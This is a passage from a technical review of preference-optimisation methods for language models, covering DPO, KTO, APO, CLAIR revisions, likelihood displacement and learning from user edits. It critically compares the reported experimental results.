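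Kim and colleagues propose a way to reset the reference without this accumulation, for students that learn from numerical rewards. Before each round, they subtract the implicit reward the student has gained since the start and train only on the remainder. If one round has produced the full change implied by the reward, the remainder is zero and the student does not change further. In their experiments, on-policy DPO with a fixed reference improved steadily with each round, whereas some existing methods got worse with more rounds.

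Others favour a moving reference. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the developers of M-DPO, a DPO variant, got better results with a moving reference than with a fixed one. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which concerns models that interpret images, offers a reason. If the initial model would almost never give the preferred answer, a student that learns the answer soon has a very large log-ratio. The DPO gradient then shrinks, even if the student still has more to learn. Resetting the reference to the current student returns the log-ratio to zero and restores the gradient. Resetting matters most when the teacher writes very differently from the student.

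The restored gradient can also reinforce errors. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences distort the student in one round, using that student as the next reference carries the distortion forward, and repeated rounds can amplify it. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated DPO and repeated IPO can both keep oscillating when preferences are cyclic.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated cycles of DPO amplify a persona trait, such as misanthropy, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Traits could grow when each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference. They did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model and used that as the reference. Restarting also discards the earlier training, so either the restart or the fixed reference could have prevented the growth. Continuing from the previous model while keeping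 the initial one as the reference would distinguish the two explanations.

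## Revised answers as preference pairs: the CLAIR and APO experiments

In SPIN and DNO, the teacher wrote its own answers without looking at the student's. A teacher can instead revise the student's answer, changing as little as possible. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared both kinds of pair using the same prompts, student and teacher. They call the revision method CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). SFT did better on the teacher's fresh answers, while DPO and KTO did better on revisions.

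### Four datasets from the same prompts

The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the teacher was GPT-4-turbo, and the 32,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo each prompt with the student's answer. They told it to reason about improvements first, then make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, copying everything that needed no correction. One revision changed the number of Parisian restaurants in an answer from two to three and kept the outline. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, mostly cases where GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs remained.

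They built three other datasets from the same prompts:

| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Student's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Fresh answers | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Student's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two student answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
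| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers from other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |

Token overlap is the number of tokens found in both answers divided by the number found in either. Edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one answer into the other. By these measures, the revisions were only slightly closer to the originals than two separate samples from the student were to each other.

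### APO-zero, APO-down and KTO-pair

The paper also introduces anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that control whether each answer's probability rises or falls, as well as the gap between them. Writing r(y) for the implicit reward βρ(y), the two main versions are

L_zero = −σ( r(y′) ) + σ( r(y) ),

L_down = σ( r(y′) ) − σ( r(y′) − r(y) ).

APO-zero trains the student to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It suits pairs whose preferred answer is better than what the student usually writes, as a good correction should be.

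APO-down is for students that already write better answers than the preferred ones. Its two terms push the preferred answer y′ in opposite directions. These pushes cancel at the first step, so the loss initially pushes down only the rejected answer. As the gap between the two answers widens, the second term's push weakens, and the loss pushes y′ down as well.

The third new loss, KTO-pair, applies KTO to both answers at once:

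L_KTO-pair = −σ( r(y′) − βz0 ) − σ( βz0 − r(y) ).

With z0 = 0, this equals APO-zero minus one, so the two losses differ only in KTO's reference point.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a student on every dataset with each of these losses, and also with DPO and SFT. They trained each student for 18 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. The learning rate started at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to zero for all the losses, and all except SFT used β = 0.1. They limited prompts and answers to 512 tokens each.

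The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of about 1,000 difficult questions with known answers. Its June and August 2024 versions contain different questions. Before training, the student scored 41.45% on the June version, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo, and 40.5% on the August version.

### Results on revisions and on fresh answers

The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

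| Loss | Revisions, June | Revisions, August | Fresh answers, June | Fresh answers, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.65 (−0.91) | 2.70 (0.92) | 2.45 (0.49) | 5.05 (2.73) |
| DPO | 0.55 (−1.68) | 5.05 (2.77) | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 (0.79) | 4.65 (2.92) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 2.25 (0.50) |
| APO-zero | 7.65 (2.93) | 5.95 (4.39) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | −1.20 (−3.61) | −6.50 (−12.51) | 1.65 (0.16) |

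The paper's main result is a 7.65-point gain from training with APO-zero on revisions, which closed 45% of the gap with GPT-4-turbo. More than half of that gain came from trivia questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On the August version, APO-zero on revisions was only 0.9 points ahead of SFT on fresh answers and only 0.6 points ahead of APO-zero on the on-policy judge data, for which GPT-4-turbo just chose between answers the student had written.

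Best-checkpoint scores are a weak basis for comparison, because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the test. The highest of 18 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. On revisions in August, the best checkpoints for SFT, DPO, KTO-pair and APO-zero were 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above their averages, so luck alone could explain the gap between each method's best and average scores. Choosing the best checkpoint most favours runs whose scores vary widely. DPO's best August checkpoint beat KTO-pair's, although DPO's average was slightly lower.

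The averages are noisy too. With about 1,000 questions, a single score has a margin of error of about three points. The same 18 DPO checkpoints lost 1.68 points on average on the June version of the test and gained 2.77 on the August version. Part of this difference may come from the starting model's score, since a baseline that is high by chance lowers every gain measured against it. Differences between loss functions on the same version of the test are therefore more reliable than the gains themselves.

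The published table also seems to contain errors. The June results for SFT on revisions are identical to those for SFT on the on-policy judge data, including the standard deviation. On the off-policy data, SFT's best June score is below its average, which is impossible. The August results for APO-zero and APO-down on fresh answers may be swapped. Each loss's average differs by more than nine points between the June and August versions, while no other average differs by more than six.

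The ranking of the preference losses is also uncertain. An appendix reports results for versions of KTO and APO-zero that treat every answer as a separate example. APO-zero is a sum of one term per answer, so splitting the pairs changes only how the answers are batched and how many steps each pass takes. Yet its August average on revisions fell from 4.39 with pairs to 1.13 without, while KTO's rose from 2.92 to 4.12. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs might differ by as much.

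The interaction between loss and data is too large to dismiss in this way. In the August averages, DPO was 1.9 points ahead of SFT on revisions and 7.1 points behind on fresh answers. The learning rate can't explain the reversal, because it was the same in all four runs. It may still have been too low for SFT. LEAP used a rate 150 times higher for SFT, but it trained with LoRA, which usually needs higher rates.

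SFT on revisions also made the student's answers 6,108 characters longer on average, compared with 160 to 966 for DPO, KTO-pair and APO-zero. The 512-token limit could have contributed, because a student that imitates truncated text doesn't learn where to stop. But SFT on the on-policy judge data had the same limit and added only 156 characters.

### Shared text cancels in DPO

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. In the median function example, both programs begin with the same header. Each header token has the same context in both, so its contribution to log π(y′) − log π(y) is zero, and DPO has no direct effect on it. The programs first differ where the original returns a value and the correction sorts the list. Later text that is the same in both programs can still contribute to the difference, because its contexts now differ. DPO makes the final line more likely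 after the sort and less likely without it.

SFT trains on every token of the correction, so if the header contains a mistake that the teacher overlooked, SFT reinforces it, while DPO does not.

The cancellation also affects gradient noise. As the section on LEAP explained, if the student wrote the rejected answer, DPO's first step points the same way as SFT's on average, whether the preferred answer is a revision or a fresh answer. The gradient from a single pair varies around this average, and how much it varies depends on how similar the two answers are.

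Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, a revision changes 10 of them, and every token adds the same amount of independent noise to the gradient. SFT then has 100 units of noise, DPO on the revision has 20, and DPO on an unrelated answer has 200. (This ignores the change of context after the first edit.) A less noisy gradient allows faster progress, so DPO should do better than SFT on light revisions and worse on unrelated answers. The CLAIR results fit this pattern, though the argument applies only near the start of training.

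SFT can get a similar benefit by leaving the shared text out of its loss. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese. An editor found the first violation in the student's reasoning and replaced fewer than two tokens on average. The student continued from there, and the editor made further edits if necessary. The researchers then trained the student either on the whole resulting text or on the edited tokens alone.

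On ReasonIF, a test of such instructions, compliance rose from 13% to 40.3% with SFT on the whole text and to 87% with SFT on the edits alone. On instruction types absent from the training data, it rose from 2% to 5% with whole-text SFT and to 68.4% with edit-only SFT. The edit-only method also penalised KL divergence from the initial model on the unedited text, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 61% to 57% after edit-only training and stayed at 61% after whole-text training.

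This comparison suggests that some of DPO's advantage on revisions comes from ignoring the shared text, which doesn't require a preference loss. Yakovleva and colleagues formulated a DPO version of their method but left the comparison to future work.

### DPO can learn the wrong difference

Two unrelated answers differ in many ways, including tone, length and layout, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning any of these differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, demonstrated this by pairing Gemma-2-9B's answer to each prompt with one from the weaker Mistral-7B. They always preferred Gemma's answer in one dataset, and used a reward model to choose between the same pairs of answers in another.

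A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.2% before DPO, 10.3% after DPO on the first dataset and 20.0% after DPO on the second. Of the most prominent changes the researchers listed in the student's answers, 23% were relevant improvements with the first dataset and 34% with the second. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the student trained to prefer Gemma's answers picked up habits like this.

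In the CLAIR experiments, the student trained on fresh answers had the same problem, because GPT-4-turbo's answer was always the preferred one. On held-out pairs, the implicit rewards changed in much the same way as with revisions, even though the test scores diverged. In both cases the student was learning to tell the answers apart, but with fresh answers many of the differences were irrelevant to quality.

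The revisions may also have been better answers, which would be a separate advantage. GPT-4-turbo had the student's draft to work from and reasoned about improvements before writing. To isolate the effect of similarity, the researchers could have given the teacher the same draft and instructions but asked it to rewrite the answer completely.

Even when the two answers in a pair are similar, one needs to be better than the other. Huang and Goyal score each pair by its difference in reward divided by its difference in wording and probability. Across datasets, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with the student's improvement. When they ignored the reward and chose the most similar pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs chosen by the full score. Some of LEAP's pairs had the same weakness, because they only reworded a step that was already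 good.

### How a corrected answer can become less likely

Yin and colleagues' three-answer example showed that the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers lose probability on average. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but it can also move to much worse ones.

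Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer even with one prompt and one-token answers. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

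This happens because a model computes each logit as the inner product of a token vector and a context vector. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (0, −1). A step of that size leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, four such steps reduce "No" to 0.25 and raise "Yes" to 0.75. (Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No".) The component that "No" and "Never" share cancels, so the update follows only their difference, and another token may match that difference better than "No" does.

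For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the model's internal vectors. Let H(y) be the sum of the context vectors at each token of answer y. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H(y′), H(y)⟩ − ‖H(y′)‖².

In tests on groups of 512 pairs, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, meaning larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. Edit distance did not predict these falls, so a small edit is not a reliable warning sign. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes in a review of the explanations that several earlier papers blamed similarity between the paired answers.

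If two answers are nearly identical, their CHES score is close to zero. If they are similar but the rejected one is longer, H(y) is usually larger than H(y′) and the score is positive. Corrections that cut text should therefore be riskier than corrections that add it, though Razin and colleagues did not test this on corrections.

Displacement did serious harm when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and in over 70% of the pairs both were refusals. Training reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

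A second mechanism is the squeezing effect. A push against one answer raises the logits of the others in proportion to their probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), the student's most confident answer then gains probability and all the others lose it. A correction is rarely the most confident answer, so this effect tends to lower its probability. After training in the CLAIR experiments, the student still assigned a higher probability to its original answer than to the revision on held-out revision pairs, even though the implicit reward was higher for the revision.

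Displacement is not always a fault. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that it occurs when the student learns from preferences something that many different answers could satisfy. The student then spreads its probability more widely, so each preferred answer loses some. In their experiments, this kind of learning was associated with better instruction-following, while more concentrated updates helped with factual questions. Displacement is a greater risk for corrections to code or mathematics, where few answers are right.

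### Ways to keep the correction likely

KTO and APO-zero weight the two answers separately, which helps when both have become less likely. Suppose the correction's log-ratio is −10 and the original's is −40, with β = 0.1 and z0 = 0. Both losses then push the correction up 11 times as strongly as they push the original down, whereas DPO pushes equally hard on both. On held-out pairs from all four datasets, APO-zero gave the preferred answers the highest implicit rewards. DPO's rewards for these answers were similar at first, then fell.

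Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) chose KTO for this reason in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*. They trained models to call software tools with the right parameters, and made the rejected examples by having another model insert errors into correct calls. The two calls in a pair often differed by only a few tokens, such as one unnecessary parameter. With DPO, the gradient shrank and the model became less likely to produce either call.

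They attribute the fading to the calls' nearly equal log-probabilities. But whenever a pair's implicit rewards are equal, DPO gives it a weight of β/2, the same as at the start of training. The fading may instead have occurred because the two calls' gradients nearly cancelled, or because the student had already learned to separate the calls. Their argument for KTO also depends on the correct call having the larger weight, which isn't true at the first step if λ_D and λ_U are equal.

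KTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing tools and parameters from 64.7 to 73.4. Cui and colleagues show training curves for DPO but no test scores, so their study doesn't establish that KTO worked better than DPO.

DPO-Positive keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, write it as

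L_DPOP = −log σ( β(ρ(y′) − ρ(y)) − λ · max(0, −ρ(y′)) ).

The DPO-Positive penalty is zero while the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was at the start of training. Below that level, the loss pushes the preferred answer up with weight β + λ and the rejected answer down with weight β. Ociepa and colleagues used β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5, so in this form the upward push becomes 51 times as strong. They chose DPO-Positive for a Polish language model after trying DPO, KTO and three other methods. Their 72,000 pairs included manually corrected answers. When explaining the choice, they cite the method's advantage on pairs with small edits but give no scores for the alternatives.

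Adding an SFT term is simpler and also directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, a 2024 paper on corrected machine translations, describes contrastive preference optimisation, which adds SFT to a version of DPO without the reference model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a related loss kept the preferred answers' implicit reward between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. The preferred answers' probability barely changed, so the model learned almost entirely to avoid the rejected ones.

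In experiments by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals. The refusal rate rose further when they instead used ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against rejected answers that are already unlikely.

### The preferred answer matters more than the rejected one

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the preferred and rejected answers separately. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations of these answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7% before DPO training.

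| Best answer preferred to: | Win rate | Answer preferred to the worst: | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 33.6% | Second worst | 25.8% |
| Middle | 34.2% | Middle | 26.7% |
| Second worst | 34.5% | Second best | 30.9% |
| Worst | 36.5% | Best | 36.5% |

The choice of rejected answer changed the result by at most 2.9 points, and the choice of preferred answer by 10.7. In another test, improving the preferred answers while keeping a similar quality gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with the same preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. For corrections, the quality of the teacher's revision should therefore matter more than how bad the original was. However, the answers in these pairs were not revisions of each other, so the study provides little evidence about the benefit of shared text.

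Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same preferred answers. For DPO, they kept these answers fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the student during training. They prove that, for small β, this form of DPO approximates SFT with a KL penalty. The win rates were close, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for SFT on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset.

In the CLAIR experiments, DPO did far worse than SFT on fresh teacher answers. The rejected answers there also came from the student, but it wrote them only once, before training, and then trained on them 18 times. DPO approximates SFT only if the current student would still write the rejected answers. Once the student stops writing them, DPO still pushes their probability down, and this push no longer averages out to zero. Sampling new rejected answers during training might therefore have improved DPO's results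 on the fresh teacher answers.

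## Learning from user edits: when imitation wins and when preference wins

People who draft emails or summaries with a language model often edit the draft before using it, so ordinary use of a deployed model produces corrections. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit provides a target for SFT, a preference pair for DPO, and an amount of editing that reinforcement learning can try to reduce. Their theory favours SFT when users edit drafts into very good answers, and DPO when users stop short of that. In their experiments SFT behaved roughly as predicted, but DPO's success depended more on the task than on the user.

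### A model of the user

The student, with policy π_ref, writes a draft y, and the user turns it into y′ with probability q(y′|y). (The formulas leave out the prompt.) A user who accepts the draft returns y′ = y. The cost c(y) is the average edit distance between the draft and the user's version. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted reference, here favouring low cost instead of high reward:

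π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( −c(y)/β ).

The main assumption, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, links the user's habits to this ideal policy:

q(y′|y) / q(y|y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

If the ideal policy is seven times as likely to give one answer as another, a user must be seven times as likely to edit the worse answer into the better one as the reverse.

This is enough to produce Bradley-Terry preferences, even though one text in each pair is an edit of the other. Two texts a and b can form a pair in two ways. The student may write a and the user change it to b, with probability π_ref(a)·q(b|a), or the student may write b and the user change it to a, with probability π_ref(b)·q(a|b). Dividing the first probability by the sum of both, and applying the balance equation, gives the probability that b is the edited version:

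P(b preferred to a) = σ( (c(a) − c(b))/β ).

Suppose the student gives three answers probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the ideal policy gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The user replaces a share s of all drafts with fresh draws from the ideal policy, which satisfies the balance equation for any s. The user changes the second answer to the first with probability 0.6 × s × 0.7 = 0.42s, and the first to the second with probability 0.1 × s × 0.1 = 0.01s. Among edits between these two answers, the first is the edited version in 42 out of 43, however often the user edits.

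### SFT's lasting error and DPO's need for coverage

With unlimited data, SFT learns the distribution of the final texts, including drafts the user left unchanged. In the example, that distribution is s·π* + (1 − s)·π_ref. The first answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.64 if s is 0.9, but only to 0.22 if s is 0.2. DPO learns from how often each text in a pair is the edited one, which doesn't depend on s. If the coefficient in its loss is 1, it ideally raises that probability to 0.70 in both cases.

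For the general result, let γ_min be the lowest probability, over all drafts, that an edit produces the best answer. Editing leaves the ideal policy unchanged and moves at least a share γ_min of every other policy's drafts to the best answer. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing therefore multiplies the distance to the ideal policy by at most 1 − γ_min. The distance D is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their bound for SFT is, in simplified form,

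J(π_SFT) − J(π*) ≤ K · [ √( ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) + (1 − γ_min) · D(π_ref, π*) ].

J is the average cost plus the KL penalty, n is the number of edits, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent. The bound fails with probability at most δ, and K depends on the largest possible cost and log-ratio. More edits shrink the first term but not the second. In the example, D is 0.6, and s = 0.2 gives γ_min = 0.14. The bound allows a lasting distance of 0.52, and the true distance is 0.48.

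DPO has no such lasting term. Its excess cost falls below any chosen ε once

n ≥ K′ · C² · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε².

C measures coverage. It is large if the trained student's errors in comparing answers can be much bigger on its own answers than on the pairs in the data. The other factor, K′, grows very quickly with the size of the log-ratios, because the logistic function is nearly flat when they are large. If log-ratios can reach 2, K′ contains a factor of at least 3,200. If they can reach 5, the factor is at least 485 million. Training can easily change the log-probability of a whole answer by more than 5, so the bound gives no realistic estimate of how many edits DPO needs.

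A third bound covers reinforcement learning on a fitted cost model. It requires good coverage only of the ideal policy's answers, and suits cases where the cost is simple to predict. Misra and colleagues did not test this method because it was hard to implement.

They also show that collecting fresh edits each round lets SFT overcome its lasting error. If the user in the example keeps editing the retrained student's drafts and SFT runs again each time, with s still at 0.2, the first answer's probability rises from 0.22 to 0.32, then 0.39, and reaches 0.64 after ten rounds. DAgger uses the same remedy, but with new situations instead of new drafts from the student.

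### How plausible the assumptions are

In the example, the balance equation requires a user who receives the best answer to sometimes change it into the worst one, which would be strange behaviour. If real users never do this, the labels for this pair always favour the best answer, and the DPO loss has no finite minimum. Even if users satisfied the equation, long texts rarely recur, so the data would hardly ever contain the same pair in both directions.

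The equation also requires the user to favour edits toward texts to which the model assigns high probability, because π* contains π_ref. For a given user and β, only one reference policy can satisfy the equation, so replacing the model would violate it even if the user's habits stayed the same.

Applying γ_min to real text is also difficult. Any editor has a close to zero probability of producing one particular 200-word email, so the SFT bound guarantees only that the student ends up about as close to the ideal as it started. γ_min makes more sense if all equally good texts count as one answer.

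The paper's only worked example is a user who ignores the draft (s = 1). That user's edits are samples from the ideal policy, so SFT has no lasting error, although the bound still allows for one.

The DPO proof assumes each edit is an independent draw from the ideal policy, which is true only if the user ignores the draft. For the user above, the draft and the edit differ only s times as often as the proof assumes. Correcting for this multiplies the required number of edits by 1/s², which is 1.2 for s = 0.9 and 25 for s = 0.2. Weak editing hurts DPO too, but more data can make up for it, whereas SFT needs edits of new drafts.

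### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested the theory with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student and Qwen3-32B as a simulated user. The tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). That earlier work used past edits to infer a description of the user's preferences, then prompted the model with it instead of fine-tuning. The articles came from four collections, including books and scientific papers. Each collection had a hidden list of preferences, such as short bullet points or a question-and-answer format, and the student had to work out from the article which style the user would want.

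A strong editor applied every preference on the list, and a weak editor applied a random selection of them. Both have the same ideal answer, but the weak editor's changes often fall short of it. Each editor supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. All tests used the strong editor and 200 new examples.

The table gives the mean edit cost, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft. Lower is better. The figures in brackets come from a transfer test with the same students, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replaced Qwen as the user.

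| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.86) | 0.51 (0.42) | 0.49 (0.42) |
| SFT | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.93 (0.77) | 0.42 (0.34) | 0.45 (0.39) |
| DPO | 1.08 (0.97) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.34 (0.30) | 0.34 (0.30) |
| DPO with SFT term | 0.21 (0.18) | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.34 (0.24) | 0.49 (0.40) |
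| Choice among the three | 0.28 (0.25) | 0.44 (0.34) | 0.42 (0.31) | 0.37 (0.34) |

On summaries, SFT did much worse after training on the weak editor's changes, as the theory predicts, and the transfer test confirms this. On emails, the difference for SFT was small. DPO's results on emails were the same with both editors, which also fits the theory. But on summaries, DPO did better with the weak editor than with the strong one, and with the strong one it did worse than no training. The theory doesn't explain why stronger editing would make DPO's results worse, unless strong edits also make coverage worse.

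DPO's lead over SFT on summaries with the weak editor is unreliable. SFT's cost varied by ±0.19 over three seeds, and in the transfer test SFT had the lower cost, 0.770 against 0.780 for DPO. That leaves one clear win for SFT, on summaries with the strong editor, and two for DPO, on emails with either editor.

The amount of rewriting may explain these wins better than γ_min does. With the untrained student, the strong editor's changes came to 0.95 of the draft's length for summaries and 0.51 for emails. SFT won where the edits were heaviest, and DPO where they were lighter. The CLAIR experiments had the same pattern, with DPO ahead of SFT on revisions and far behind on fresh answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) also got better results from preference pairs made from successive small revisions than from pairs containing full rewrites.

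Tuning may have favoured SFT. Misra and colleagues chose every method's settings by the log-probability of 200 held-out edits, which is what SFT maximises. For DPO, they tried loss coefficients of only 0.1 and 0.5, although their theory sets the coefficient to 1. In the three-answer example, a coefficient of 0.5 would, in the ideal case, give the first answer a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.70, and 0.1 would bring it almost to 1.

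### DPO's repeated text

Students trained with DPO, with or without an SFT term, tended to repeat text until they reached the 1,000-token limit. For every method, Misra and colleagues therefore cut off any output once it had begun repeating 200 consecutive characters. The DPO scores include the effect of this filter, and without it the students' outputs would probably have needed more editing.

Repetition can't fully explain the edit cost of 1.08 on summaries. Edit distance never exceeds the length of the longer text, so a cost above 1 is possible only when the user's version is longer than the draft. Some drafts must therefore have been too short after trimming.

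*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) also reports that DPO collapsed, on a task where the model fills a gap in existing code, while SFT on the preferred answers alone did about as well as the best preference method. The paper's explanation is that DPO can favour anything that differs from the rejected answer, including code that continues past the gap. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), DPO on pairs with human text preferred and model text rejected at first produced malformed outputs. Its settings (a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, β = 0.2 and two passes over the data) were all within the range that Misra and colleagues searched. SFT had a milder fault in the same paper, where it copied surface features of teachers' comments on essays, so that 41.5% of its comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the teachers'.

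### Combining the losses or choosing among policies

The combined loss is the DPO loss plus λ times the SFT loss, with λ between 0.5 and 1. On summaries, it cut the cost to 0.21 with the strong editor and 0.36 with the weak one, far below what either loss achieved alone. The SFT term plausibly helps by keeping the probability of the edited text high, as it did in the experiments on displacement.

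The student learned the users' formats better than it learned when to use them. It correctly used a question-and-answer format for one article, but also used it for an article whose user wanted foreshadowing and emojis.

On emails with the weak editor, the combined loss did no better than no training, although SFT and DPO each helped. Misra and colleagues suspect a poor choice of λ, since a value that gives held-out edits high probability may not be the one that reduces editing. Adding an SFT term also doesn't guarantee stable training. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined the losses to train agents to favour shortened records of their work over the raw ones, and one run diverged.

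Misra and colleagues' alternative is to train all three students and choose among them during use. A bandit algorithm, a rule for trying several options while favouring those that have worked, makes the choice. It tries each student once, then picks the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α · √( log t / N ),

where t is the number of drafts so far and N is how many of them that student wrote. The second term gives rarely used students another chance and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

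The bandit came fairly close to the best student on summaries. On emails with the strong editor, its cost of 0.42 was slightly above that of all three students it chose from, but this difference can only be chance. Misra and colleagues emphasise the bandit's largest gap to the best method across the four settings, which was 0.159, against 0.161 for the combined loss. In the transfer test, the bandit's largest gap was 0.086, against 0.096 for the combined loss. These differences are too small to show that the bandit is more robust. It is still useful when nobody knows in advance which loss suits a user, because it needs only the edits that the user makes anyway.

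### Edits by translators and clinicians

Simulated users follow a fixed list of preferences and see the same information as the student. Professional translators and clinicians often don't, and the drafts they edit may come from another model.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* used professional corrections of translations from English drafted by older machine translation systems. The student could already translate into German, where IPO scored 97.2 on an automatic quality measure and SFT 97.0. In Russian, the student often translated its instructions instead of the text, and IPO alone reached only 72.9, against 93.6 for SFT. This is an extreme case of the coverage problem, because a preference loss can reorder texts that the student would never write and still leave them all unlikely. SFT could also learn from the 57% of Russian drafts that the editors had left unchanged, which gave IPO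 no preference to learn from.

SFT also had a drawback there, because it raised the probability of the uncorrected drafts, which share most of their text with the corrections. In Russian, the probability of the drafts increased more than that of the corrections. SFT followed by a loss combining IPO with an SFT term gave the best results in both languages, at 97.6 for German and 94.8 for Russian.

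Corrections to an older system's output can be worse than what a new model writes unaided. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on translators' edits of an earlier system's output. The edits were better than the new model's translations in a few respects, such as style, and worse in most others. On English-to-Hindi translation, SFT raised the share of segments passing seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4. DPO's learning rate may have been too low, since all the methods used the same rate and DPO hardly changed any of the seven scores.

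Dhaipule and colleagues' own loss raised the share by 14.9 points, and professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller set. The loss builds on APO-down, which makes both texts in a pair less likely. It adds a penalty if the model's own original translation becomes less likely, and a KL term at each token. APO-down alone gained 0.6 points, and adding only the penalty brought the gain to 7.4. The improvement came with a 5.4-point drop in the proportion of segments that passed the accuracy check.

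SFT improved quality only slightly, but its translations were the most similar to the translators' edits by three of the four automatic measures. The edits had kept much of the old system's wording, so similarity to them was a poor measure of quality. Misra and colleagues' edit cost avoids this particular problem because the user edits the student's new draft.

Medical notes were an early source of real edits. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained on 1,279 examples that physicians and scribes had edited in their normal work. They aligned each draft with its edited version word by word. Their loss lowers the probability of words the user removed and raises the probability of words the user kept or added. They report that it beat DPO on this kind of data. It may do better because it identifies which words changed, which DPO's whole-answer log-ratio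 does only indirectly.

Clinicians also add facts the model couldn't have known, such as something a patient said outside the recording. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45% of edited notes in a set of 30,000 real encounters contain such additions. This is the realisability gap from LEAP in a natural setting. SFT imitates these additions, and a preference loss would reward them.

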